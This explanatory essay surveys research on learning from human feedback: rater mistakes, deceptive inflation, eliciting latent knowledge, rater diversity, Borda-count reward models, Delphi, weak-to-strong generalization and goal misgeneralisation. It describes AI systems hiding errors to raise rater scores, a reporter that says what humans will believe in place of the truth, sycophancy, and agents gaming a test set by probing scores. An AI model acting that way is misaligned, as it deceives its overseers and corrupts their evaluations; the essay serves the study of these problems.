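Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 and a skipped installation 0, and that attempts succeed half the time. An agent that reports errors openly has a true average value of 1 (half of 6 plus half of −4). Hiding errors reduces it to 0.5. But when the log shows nothing, the rater thinks a hidden failure is 20% likely and a skipped task 80% likely, so she gives a score of −1. Hiding errors then scores 2.5 on average, while honest reporting still scores 1, so the policy learns to hide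 its errors. Honest reporting would score higher only if she thought a hidden failure was more than 80% likely when the log shows nothing.

Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when the policy raises its score by making the rater overestimate it more. A rater who is too suspicious causes a different problem, which they call overjustification. Suppose a successful installation normally logs nothing, but the rater assumes an empty log means the agent did nothing. The policy then learns to produce long, detailed logs that she would rather not read. She underestimates it less, but the true value of its work falls.

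Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two problems must occur when three conditions hold: each history always produces the same observation, the policy that is best by the rater's scores is not truly best, and the truly best policy is not best by her scores. The theorem also applies to DPO, which has no separate reward model.

If developers know exactly what the rater believes in each situation, they can partly correct for her mistakes. In three of four small simulations, this correction led to the best policy where standard training had failed, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the rater's choices did not contain enough information. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so developers cannot tell from the rater's choices how much she would mind the difference.

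### Predicting the rater instead of the truth

A learner that has information its raters lack could learn either to report that information or to predict what the raters will believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some actions would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, and the camera would still show what looks like a diamond. To predict the picture correctly, the system must in some way represent the theft.

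The developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the training answers after watching the video. The developers hope for a "direct translator", which puts the system's knowledge into words. But they might get a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. If the diamond is gone but the camera shows a fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

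If people label every training case correctly, the translator and the simulator give the same answers and have the same loss, so the data cannot favour either reporter. If people make predictable mistakes, the data favours the simulator. Suppose clever fakes fool them in 100 of 10,000 training cases. The translator then disagrees with those 100 labels, while the simulator matches them all. Collecting ten times as much data of the same kind increases the difference to 1,000 labels, which strengthens the evidence for the wrong reporter. Random mistakes would not have this effect, because neither reporter could predict them.

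Christiano, Cotra and Xu deliberately look for the worst plausible case and do not claim that training would usually produce the simulator. They think developers have promising ways to remove or tolerate labelling errors, and they worry more that training might produce the simulator even with perfect labels. If learning naturally favoured the translator, training would still produce it despite some small number of mistakes.

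A result from Sharma and colleagues suggests that a reward model can hold information that its usual scores do not reflect. They put a request for truthful answers, and a promise to give them, at the start of each conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored. The model then selected more truthful answers, although the network itself had not changed. It could evidently detect some falsehoods that it had not been penalising enough. This does not show that it had learned to simulate its raters, since it may only have given truth too little weight.

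### Do more capable learners copy mistakes more faithfully?

Suppose raters judge medical answers correctly 95% of the time, and go wrong only when a bad answer cites an invented clinical trial. A simple learner that cannot recognise invented trials may treat the wrong labels as noise and learn to prefer medically sound answers. A more capable learner also learns the raters' error, so it predicts every label. On held-out labels from the same raters, it scores 100% and the simple learner scores 95%, even though the simple learner judges every answer correctly and the more capable one gets 5% wrong.

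Greater capability can also make a reward model more accurate. If raters slightly favour long answers and strongly favour correct ones, a small model may learn only the preference for length, because length is easier to detect than correctness. A larger model can learn both. So greater capability helps when the raters' mistakes are easier to learn than the truth, and hurts when they are harder to learn.

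The evidence does not settle which is more common. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites earlier work by Perez and colleagues in which sycophancy tended to increase with model size. But when Sharma and colleagues tested how much users' mistaken suggestions lowered five assistants' accuracy, GPT-4's fell the least. Those assistants came from three companies and differed in training as well as ability.

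Gao and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison using an artificial judge. Larger reward models trained on the same labels led to better results by that judge's standard. But the judge was right by definition, so the experiment could not show whether the models had learned what is good or had learned to copy the judge. To find out, researchers could plant a known mistake in the labels, such as a preference for invented trials, train reward models of several sizes on them, and test each model on cases where the planted mistake gives the wrong verdict.

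## What if the raters' values differ from those of the people served?

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman who tells a chatbot that she is struggling with a loss. One answer comforts her by appealing to her faith, and another reminds her that healing takes time. A secular rater who picks the second answer hasn't made a mistake, but if most of the chatbot's users are religious, the reward model learns a preference they don't share. More time and better information reduce a rater's factual mistakes, but they wouldn't help here because the rater would still pick the same answer.

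### Who the raters are

For the 2022 study that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, three quarters were under 35, about half described themselves as Southeast Asian, and about a third as white. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%). The 21 raters surveyed for an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), were more likely to be white and American.

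The contractors' backgrounds were only one influence on the feedback. Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors partly for how often they agreed with the researchers on rankings and on which texts were sensitive, with a rough cutoff of 75%. The researchers also wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room, and they acknowledge that the system was partly aligned to their own preferences. For borderline cases, they instructed raters to consider which output they themselves would rather receive from a customer assistant, which makes the rater's taste the standard even if the user's is different.

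Contractors who provided the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second, unscreened group agreed 77.3% of the time. Reward models trained on choices from four fifths of the contractors predicted 72.4% of those contractors' choices and 69.6% of the remaining contractors' choices. The feedback therefore did not depend much on which contractors gave it. But both groups came from the same two suppliers, and only about 1% of the reward model's training prompts asked for a moral judgment, so these figures mostly describe agreement about ordinary tasks.

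An agreement rate of 73% can also result from very different patterns of disagreement. Raters might split 84 to 16 on every pair of outputs, perhaps through carelessness. Or they might agree completely on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the other 54%, which would look more like a real dispute. Developers need several ratings of the same pair to distinguish these cases, and in the 2022 study most comparisons had only one rater.

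Outsiders know less about the raters behind commercial systems than about those behind public research datasets, partly because, as Lambert notes, contracts often restrict the release of data. OpenAI published its 2022 instructions to raters but later deleted them, and Lambert recovered a copy. Since 2024, OpenAI has published a Model Spec describing how its models should behave, but Lambert notes that the link between raters' choices and that behaviour remains largely unaudited. Zhang and colleagues report that one widely used public dataset, 169,352 comparisons from Anthropic, came from just 115 raters.

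### How much do preferences vary?

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, including some that were controversial in their own community. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a sliding scale from "terrible" to "perfect".

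Participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Their favourite models also varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation is chance, because random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings. Participants also brought up different topics, which affected how well each model did.

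Kirk and colleagues then simulated giving one group the power to choose a model for everyone. They drew samples of Americans, found the model each sample rated highest, and measured how other Americans had rated that model. Samples of 100 men tended to choose models that served the whole population worse than those chosen by representative samples. Samples of 100 white people chose models that served the whole population slightly better but served people who were not white worse.

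No model was most participants' first choice. In the American sample, participants chose the most popular model first 45% of the time when it appeared alongside other models, compared with the 25% expected by chance with four options. All the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and the sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated, so preferences worldwide may vary more.

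Zhang and colleagues used larger and more representative samples. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations. For each prompt, they saw a standard answer from a Llama model and three prepared answers. Most sets of prepared answers varied along one of two scales researchers use to compare values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

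In every country, people's average choices clustered around the middle of both scales, but many people fell towards each end. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers were secular and favoured self-expression. Only 41% of people scored within the range the models' answers covered. The main analysis left out every time someone chose the standard Llama answer, so it shows which values people prefer when the options differ in values, and doesn't mean that the other 59% would dislike an ordinary chatbot. An AI judge classified the models' answers, and it matched the researchers' labels on 80 to 91% of the prepared answers.

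### Raters can choose only from what they see

The narrow range of answers also affects training, because raters usually choose among answers written by a language model. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers to each prompt, at least one expressed traditional values on only 15% of prompts, and at least one emphasised security on 30%. A religious rater who sees four secular answers has to pick a secular one. Recruiting more religious raters would not change the data, so even a well-chosen trainer may be unable to give useful feedback when the training cases are faulty.

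To address this, the researchers asked a single model for four answers that "represent diverse values", which raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. They then used prompts from PRISM to try to train models towards each end of the two scales. Models trained with ordinary sampling expressed the intended values more strongly than the originals about as often as chance would predict, while those trained on the more varied answers did so about 70 to 90% of the time. The same AI judge supplied the preferences and marked the results, so the experiment shows that the range of options matters, but not that real users would be happier.

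Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters from the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on a single prompt. A standard reward model, however, combines those opinions into one score per answer.

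### What does one score do to disagreement?

If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley–Terry formula fits a gap between their scores of

ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

If 60% of raters prefer A, the gap is the same whether the other 40% find A slightly worse or deeply offensive. It is also the same if nobody has a settled opinion and every rater picks A 60% of the time.

Training a policy then makes the split more lopsided, just as it can strengthen a slight preference for agreement. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, and β, the weight of the penalty for drift, is again 0.1, the odds of A over B become e^(0.41/0.1), or about 58 to 1. The policy gives A about 98% of the time, so the 40% who prefer B hardly ever see it.

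*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats disagreement as a case of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. In its example, a company trains a chatbot to help American students apply to college. Most of the company's customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms those who needed to know about it.

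Suppose 80% of students lose 1 point of benefit when the answer mentions the grant, and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it benefits students by 3.2 points on average (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1). But 80% of raters prefer the answer without it, so that answer's score is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39.

A better way of fitting the scores cannot fix this. If the poorer students gained only 2 points, the average effect of mentioning the grant would be a loss of 0.4, but every rater would make the same choice as before. The same comparisons can come from a population that gains on average or from one that loses, so no method can determine from the comparisons alone which answer is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general. They also identify a less troubling case, in which hidden influences affect every answer in the same random way. The scores then usually rank answers by average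 benefit, much as they can when raters make random slips.

### A hidden voting rule

With more than two answers, the result can also differ from what most raters want. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each of the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen evenly, and a model that can give any answer any score.

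Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, so its average win rate, or Borda count, is 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore gives B the highest score, even though most raters think A is the best answer.

That may be a reasonable compromise, because B is everyone's first or second choice and A is the last choice of 40 raters. But if the developers had left out C, A would have won, so the choice of answers to compare can settle a disagreement between raters. Raters also have an incentive to lie. If the 60 who like A falsely rank B last, B's count falls to 40% and A wins. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but users with strong political views might, especially if they can coordinate.

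### What are the alternatives?

Ouyang and colleagues suggest training models that can adapt to different groups. Religious and secular users could then each get the kind of comfort they prefer. Developers would have to decide which groups to recognise and what to do about people who belong to several. They would also have to consider people outside the group, because a model trained for the town whose jury convicted an innocent man would learn the town's prejudices, and those would affect the defendant as well as the users.

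Another option is to keep one reward model but have it predict a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's comparisons. Some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, but the reward model had no information about which standard each rater had used. The researchers then tested the model on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

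| Reward model | Training comparisons | Scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, ordinary use | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, cautious use | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by a score near the bottom of its predicted range, which penalises answers that do very badly by one of the two standards. Predicting a range did not help by itself. The range also revealed the disagreement. In one version of the method, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

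Developers using this method have to decide how cautious to be. A rule that avoids any answer one group strongly dislikes can prevent serious harm, but it can also suppress an accurate answer that offends a few people. The two standards in this experiment came from the researchers' instructions, so the results do not show how well the method would handle a dispute between cultures.

Developers could also choose a voting rule openly instead of getting Borda counting by default. Lambert recommends learning from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. He also notes that, as the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950, no voting rule can meet a few basic conditions of fairness at once. In the grant example, majority rule leaves the grant out, while a rule that maximises average benefit includes it. Averaging requires a measure of how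 much people care, such as PRISM's sliding scales, but two people may mean different things by the same position on a scale. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to raters from a minority that a text especially affects, but someone has to decide who is affected and how much extra weight they get.

Developers can also consult the public about principles. Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, want to avoid both rule by experts, who may overlook what other people value, and rule by majority preference, which may override minorities. They propose collecting people's moral intuitions in controlled experiments, filtering out biased ones, and asking for reasons that could justify the rest. Public debate and political institutions would deal with any remaining disagreements.

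Their proposal relies heavily on the filter. They define an intuition as a moral judgment that comes quickly and with substantial confidence, but Kahneman and Klein found that sound intuitions can't be told from faulty ones by how confident people are in them. The filter works best for influences that nearly everyone rejects, such as a defendant's race. It is less useful when people disagree about whether something is a bias, as they do about favouring one's own family or country.

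### Delphi

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of Delphi, a system that researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and several universities trained directly on people's moral verdicts. When a user types "helping a friend spread fake news", Delphi replies "it's bad". The researchers started with a language model with 11 billion parameters and trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. Most of these judgments came from educated white crowdworkers in the United States.

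The researchers took these judgments from existing datasets. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), an earlier report on the project, they left the crowdworkers' verdicts unchanged. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), a study of Delphi's moral philosophy, notes that for some of these datasets little is known about the raters except that they worked on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

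On situations held out from training, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' verdicts 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, which had not trained on the Norm Bank. Delphi's verdicts also changed with context. It labeled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The variety of training cases mattered as well as their number. Training on a mix of simple situations ("speaking") and more detailed ones ("speaking loudly in a library") gave 89.7% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for a set of simple situations seven times as large.

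The test on which Delphi outscored GPT-4 measures agreement with a particular group of raters. Jiang and colleagues take the gap as evidence that ordinary language models have a limited moral sense, but GPT-4's answers may sometimes have differed from the raters' for good reasons or because it used a different standard. GPT-3's score rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included examples of the raters' judgments. A few examples probably did not make it more moral, so much of its original shortfall may have come from a prompt that didn't make clear what kind of answer would be scored as correct.

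Delphi was less consistent on cases far from everyday life. As Nautilus reported, it called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Its short verdicts do not show whether that distinction rests on anything more than the wording, though a person might be able to defend it. Jiang and colleagues also report that Delphi has limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. They warn that a system built on crowdworkers' verdicts can pick up prejudices the crowdworkers share. Some of the bias could instead come from the underlying language model's original training text. Researchers could separate the two sources by training the same model on verdicts from a different population and comparing the results.

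Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, disputed the claim that the data for an early version of Delphi was morally diverse. All the source datasets drew partly or wholly on Reddit, whose users are younger and more often male than the general population, and the raters with known backgrounds were overwhelmingly white and American. To check Delphi's free-text answers, its developers had asked three crowdworkers about each one and kept the majority verdict. If 40% of people reject an answer, a majority of three will still accept it about 65% of the time, and the label won't show the disagreement.

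Talat and colleagues also argued that Delphi was prescriptive, although its creators claimed it was purely descriptive. A survey that finds most Americans disapprove of an action describes their opinion, but a system that replies "it's wrong" gives the user a moral judgment. Conflicting verdicts are useful in a survey, whereas a system that gives a single answer has to discard some of them. The researchers also argued that an average of opinions cannot replace ethics, which develops through argument and dissent. A version of Delphi trained on American opinions from 1990 would presumably have labeled same-sex marriage wrong, and would have kept doing so after the public changed its mind.

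Jiang and colleagues concede part of this in their 2025 article. They describe Delphi as predicting the judgments of participants in the United States, and they do not necessarily endorse the judgments in the Norm Bank. But they defend learning from examples, because researchers who write down rules have to rely more on their own values. They cite a procedure that Rawls proposed in 1951, in which a philosopher looks for patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. Rawls's later method, reflective equilibrium, also uses general principles to correct those judgments. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose combining crowdworkers' judgments with rules such as principles of justice, and they tested two systems of this kind.

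A system like the one Jiang and colleagues propose, in which researchers' rules can overrule crowdworkers' verdicts, would help with a prejudice that a widely accepted principle condemns, but someone still has to choose the principles. In reflective equilibrium, people revise their own judgments, whereas this system can overrule crowdworkers without giving them a say. To follow Rawls more closely, researchers could show raters the principle that conflicts with their verdict and ask which of the two they would give up.

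## Are the two conditions necessary, and are they enough?

Greene says that a learner that lacks either good data or a good trainer will have unreliable intuitions, but he leaves open what else good intuitions require. A learner that judges well despite unrepresentative training cases or faulty feedback would refute his claim, and one that judges badly despite good data and a good trainer would show that the two conditions are not enough. AI researchers can look for such learners more easily than psychologists because they control the training cases and the feedback.

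### A student that outperforms its trainer

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, deliberately gave capable language models a trainer that was worse at the task than they were. They were concerned about future AI systems whose work people cannot judge reliably, such as a million lines of complicated code. In their experiments, a small model stood in for the human rater. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect trainer. Their measure of success is

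share recovered = (student − trainer) / (ceiling − trainer)

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct answers. In one experiment, an old image-recognition network labelled 56.6% of test images correctly. A stronger network that learned from its labels reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when it learned from correct ones. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, or 41.5%.

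The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family:

| Task | Share recovered by plain training | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, including ethics, common sense and sentiment | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80%, after rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | From almost nothing to over 40%, depending on the gap in size | Higher, after training through a chain of intermediate models |
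| Predicting raters' choices for ChatGPT's reward model | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | 10 to 20 points more, after the student first learned to predict the text of the answers |

Students outperformed their trainers in virtually every setting, so a trainer does not have to be as good as its student becomes. But a student can outperform its trainer and still be unreliable. The image network was wrong about more than a third of the images, and students recovered least on reward modelling, the task closest to the practical problem.

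These trainers also lacked ability rather than good values, since they had learned from correct answers and were attempting the right task. If a trainer rewards the wrong goal, as the commercial skipper did, a more talented apprentice will only get better at pursuing that goal.

### When does the student copy the mistakes?

Burns and colleagues suggest that pretraining, the initial training on a huge amount of text, has already taught the larger model much of what it needs, so the labels only have to indicate which task to do. To copy the trainer's mistakes as well, the model would have to learn when the trainer makes them.

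They tested this idea on science questions. In one version, the trainer used only some of the information available to the student, so the student could reproduce the trainer's verdicts and was hardly more accurate than the trainer. In another, they made the labels equally inaccurate by randomly reversing correct answers, and the student was much more accurate than its labels. They then added random errors to the verdicts of a trainer that the student could imitate. The student was about as accurate as that trainer had been without the added errors, so it had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

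The length of training matters too. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would copy every mistake and recover nothing. When the student was much larger than its trainer, its true accuracy on reward modelling often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the peak would have added about five points to the share recovered, but the researchers could find the peak only by checking the correct answers.

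Larger students copied fewer of the trainer's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold when people are the trainers. A language model's training includes little that would help it predict a smaller model's errors, but it includes a great deal of human writing, which may make people's errors easy to predict.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical account. For tasks with numerical outputs, it proves that under certain assumptions

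student's error ≤ trainer's error − disagreement between them

If the trainer's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. A student that copies its trainer exactly never disagrees with it, so the formula guarantees no improvement. The assumptions are essential because a student can also disagree with its trainer where the trainer is right. For classification, the paper concludes that the trainer must generalise well and have suitable confidence in its labels.

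### What later studies found

A weak trainer is a bigger problem when the cases are also unfamiliar. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), students did worse than their trainers on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted image. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains when trainer and student were closer in size. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that most research assumes the student's data is clean, but in practice both the trainer and the data often have systematic biases.

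*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, returned to people's preferences between chatbot answers. Its trainer had half a billion parameters and its student had four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. They then set nine AI agents to work on the problem, and within five days the agents found a method that recovered 97%.

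That figure is not good evidence that a student can do without a good trainer, because the agents' test scores were feedback from one. The agents could submit predictions for the test set as often as they liked and receive a score based on the correct answers. Agents used the scores to select lucky random starting points, and even to work out individual answers by changing one prediction at a time. The best method did also work on mathematics and coding problems that the agents had not used to develop it. But when the researchers tried another of the agents' leading methods on a larger model, with the company's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which could be due to chance.

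### From easy cases to hard ones

Researchers can test whether good data is necessary by giving a learner correct feedback on easy cases and then asking it to judge hard ones. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how well people do on them. Models trained on easy puzzles improved on somewhat harder ones, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated 2000 or higher, they did no better than models with no puzzle training, and sometimes slightly worse.

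Two 2024 papers reported more encouraging results. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, a large Llama model answered hard questions about as well when given easy examples as when given hard ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, a policy trained with a reward model that had learned only from easy problems scored 34.0. The previous best model, trained on problems of every level, scored 33.0.

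Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, argue that such studies may have overestimated how well training on easy questions carries over to harder ones. Most of the studies relied at least partly on human measures of difficulty, such as school grade. Kordi and colleagues instead measured difficulty from the recorded results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six sets of questions. They sorted each set into ten groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group at a time and tested it on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and when the difference was large, training sometimes made the model worse than before.

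Questions that people find easy were often hard for the models, so a training set labelled "easy" by human standards could contain many questions that were hard for the model and be more representative than it seemed. This may explain part of the conflict. The studies also trained models for different tasks. Kordi and colleagues trained models to answer questions, whereas the 34.0 result came from training a model to judge answers, a skill that may carry over better to hard problems.

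### Does earlier learning count?

The learners that did well despite a weak trainer or easy cases had usually learned a great deal in pretraining. Greene could count pretraining as part of their training, just as he counts ancestors' experience as part of an animal's. The student would then have had much of its good data before the weak trainer's lessons began, so it would not be an exception to his claim. But this would make the claim very hard to test, since nobody can easily list what a model learned in pretraining or what an animal's ancestors went through.

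We could instead apply the conditions only to the cases and feedback that shaped this particular judgment. Greene's claim is then false as a strict rule, because some learners make up for a fault in their training with something they learned elsewhere. It is still a good guide for learners that can't do this, like the rat that knows only what happened when it pressed the lever.

### Correct feedback can fit several rules

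A learner can get correct feedback and still learn the wrong thing. In a well-known example, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an AI agent to play a video game called CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The agent learned to run to the end, and when the researchers moved the coin, it often ran past the coin and kept going. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent can still get through the level but pursues the wrong goal.

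Every reward in training was correct. "Reach the coin" and "run to the end" earned the same reward on every level, so the rewards could not favour one rule over the other. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call this general problem underspecification. The training process does not determine which of several equally successful rules a model will learn. Testing the model on more cases from the same source does not show which rule it learned, because the rules agree on those cases too.

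In Greene's terms, the CoinRun agent had a good trainer and bad data, so it doesn't show that his conditions are insufficient when both hold. To find out whether they are, suppose the developers had drawn the training levels at random from the mix the agent would later face, with the coin somewhere else in one level out of a hundred. A rule that is wrong on a fraction ε of cases gets n random cases right with probability

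(1 − ε)ⁿ

The rule "run to the end" is wrong on 1% of levels, so it has a 37% chance of a perfect record after 100 levels but only a 0.7% chance after 500. A learner that considers many rules could still settle on a bad one that happened to fit. If it considers K rules that are each wrong on at least a fraction ε of cases, the chance that any of them has a perfect record after n cases is at most K(1 − ε)ⁿ. For a million rules and an ε of 1%, 1,673 cases are enough to bring that chance below 5%.

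Greene's conditions are therefore nearly sufficient if the cases are a fair sample of the target cases, there are enough of them, and the learner can find a rule that fits them all. Even then, the judgment is reliable only on average. A rule that is wrong once in 10,000 cases would have an 85% chance of judging all 1,673 cases correctly, and a policy trained against it could learn to produce the cases it gets wrong. A neural network can represent far more than a million rules, so developers can't use this calculation to determine how many comparisons a real reward model needs.

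### What the reward model started with

When the training cases leave a question open, the answer can depend on what the learner was like before training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models, each built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. An earlier study had used two of these reward models, trained by the same developer on the same comparisons, to score every possible one-word answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

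Across 54 versions of such questions, the Llama group favoured words about individual achievement more than the Gemma group did, and the Gemma group favoured words about relationships. The researchers found the same difference in the original language models, before anyone had trained them on preferences.

They then trained their own reward models on the same data with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the models built on Llama and those built on Gemma narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed much the same. Reducing the gap substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons. In a further test, reward models built on Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after roughly 100,000 comparisons.

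A made-up example shows why so much data might be necessary. Suppose a model starts with odds of 20 to 1 in favour of ranking freedom above love. Each relevant comparison shifts the odds towards the opposite ranking by a factor of 1.1, and other comparisons have no effect. Reversing the ranking then takes 32 relevant comparisons. If only one comparison in 3,000 is relevant, developers need about 96,000 in total.

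These experiments mostly used one-word answers, which are very different from ordinary conversation, and there is no agreed answer to whether love is greater than freedom. But if two reward models learn different values from the same cases and feedback, the cases and feedback cannot fully explain what either model learned. Whoever the final judge is, at least one of the models must disagree with that judge on any question where the two models conflict.

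### When training leaves mistakes in place

A learner can also fail to absorb the feedback it receives. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open-source reward model whose training included Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 comparisons. In 26% of the pairs in that dataset, the model gave the higher score to the answer the rater had rejected. An earlier version without this training had done so in 43% of pairs, so the training helped overall. But in 8% of pairs, the earlier version had scored the rater's preferred answer higher and the later one did not.

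Revel and colleagues call the 26% "alignment resistance", but flawed feedback may be partly responsible. They had a version of GPT-4 judge the same answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and it found no difference in 73% of pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the rater only 34% of the time where both versions of the reward model had disagreed with the rater, compared with 86% where both had agreed. Either many of the raters' choices in the first group were careless, or GPT-4 and the reward model applied a similar standard of helpfulness that differed from the raters'. Human raters also often disagree with one another, so the result is weak evidence that a learner can fail to learn from good feedback.

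### Tasks with too little to learn

Kahneman and Klein's requirement of a predictable environment is a clearer addition to Greene's list. Suppose an evaluator has to choose between answers A and B, and the final judges prefer A with probability P among all the cases that look the same to the evaluator. However it was trained, it cannot be right about those cases more often than

max(P, 1 − P)

Suppose 60% of the chatbot users who send the same message about struggling with a loss would prefer a religious answer and 40% a secular one. An evaluator that sees only the message can be right at most 60% of the time, even if the developers collect millions of such messages and each user rates the answers to her own. The training cases represent the target cases perfectly and the trainers are the final judges, but the messages don't contain the information the evaluator needs.

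More information can raise the limit. If users mentioned their beliefs, P might be 95% in one group and 5% in the other, and an evaluator could then be right 95% of the time in both. A stock trader who relies on public information is less likely to be able to raise the limit this way.

### Is the first condition true by definition?

Greene asks for "sufficiently representative" cases. If "sufficiently" means "enough to produce reliable judgment", the first condition cannot be wrong, because any learner with unreliable judgment must have lacked sufficiently representative cases. A defender of the condition can say that the coin's position mattered when the CoinRun agent fails, and that difficulty did not matter when a model trained on easy questions succeeds on hard ones, but the condition read this way predicts neither result.

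The second condition is less open to this charge because developers can check it before anyone knows how the evaluator will perform. They can show the final judges a sample of the training cases and count how often the judges agree with the raters.

Researchers can also use the first condition to make predictions. For example, they can call the Caribbean angler's training unrepresentative of fishing in Manitoba without waiting for her to fail there. To test such predictions, they have to choose a measure of how training cases differ from target cases, apply it before they see the results, and say what result would count against the predictions.

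### Measuring representativeness in advance

Kordi and colleagues provide a measure that could serve in such a test. They estimated difficulty with a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

Here θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. This is the Bradley–Terry curve with a question in place of the rival answer. The researchers estimated β from other models' past results, then checked that newer models also did worse on questions with a higher β.

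The first condition then predicts that training will help less as the gap in difficulty grows. This prediction mostly held, although the 2024 studies had seemed to suggest it would fail. On one set of science questions, however, training hardly helped, whatever the size of the gap.

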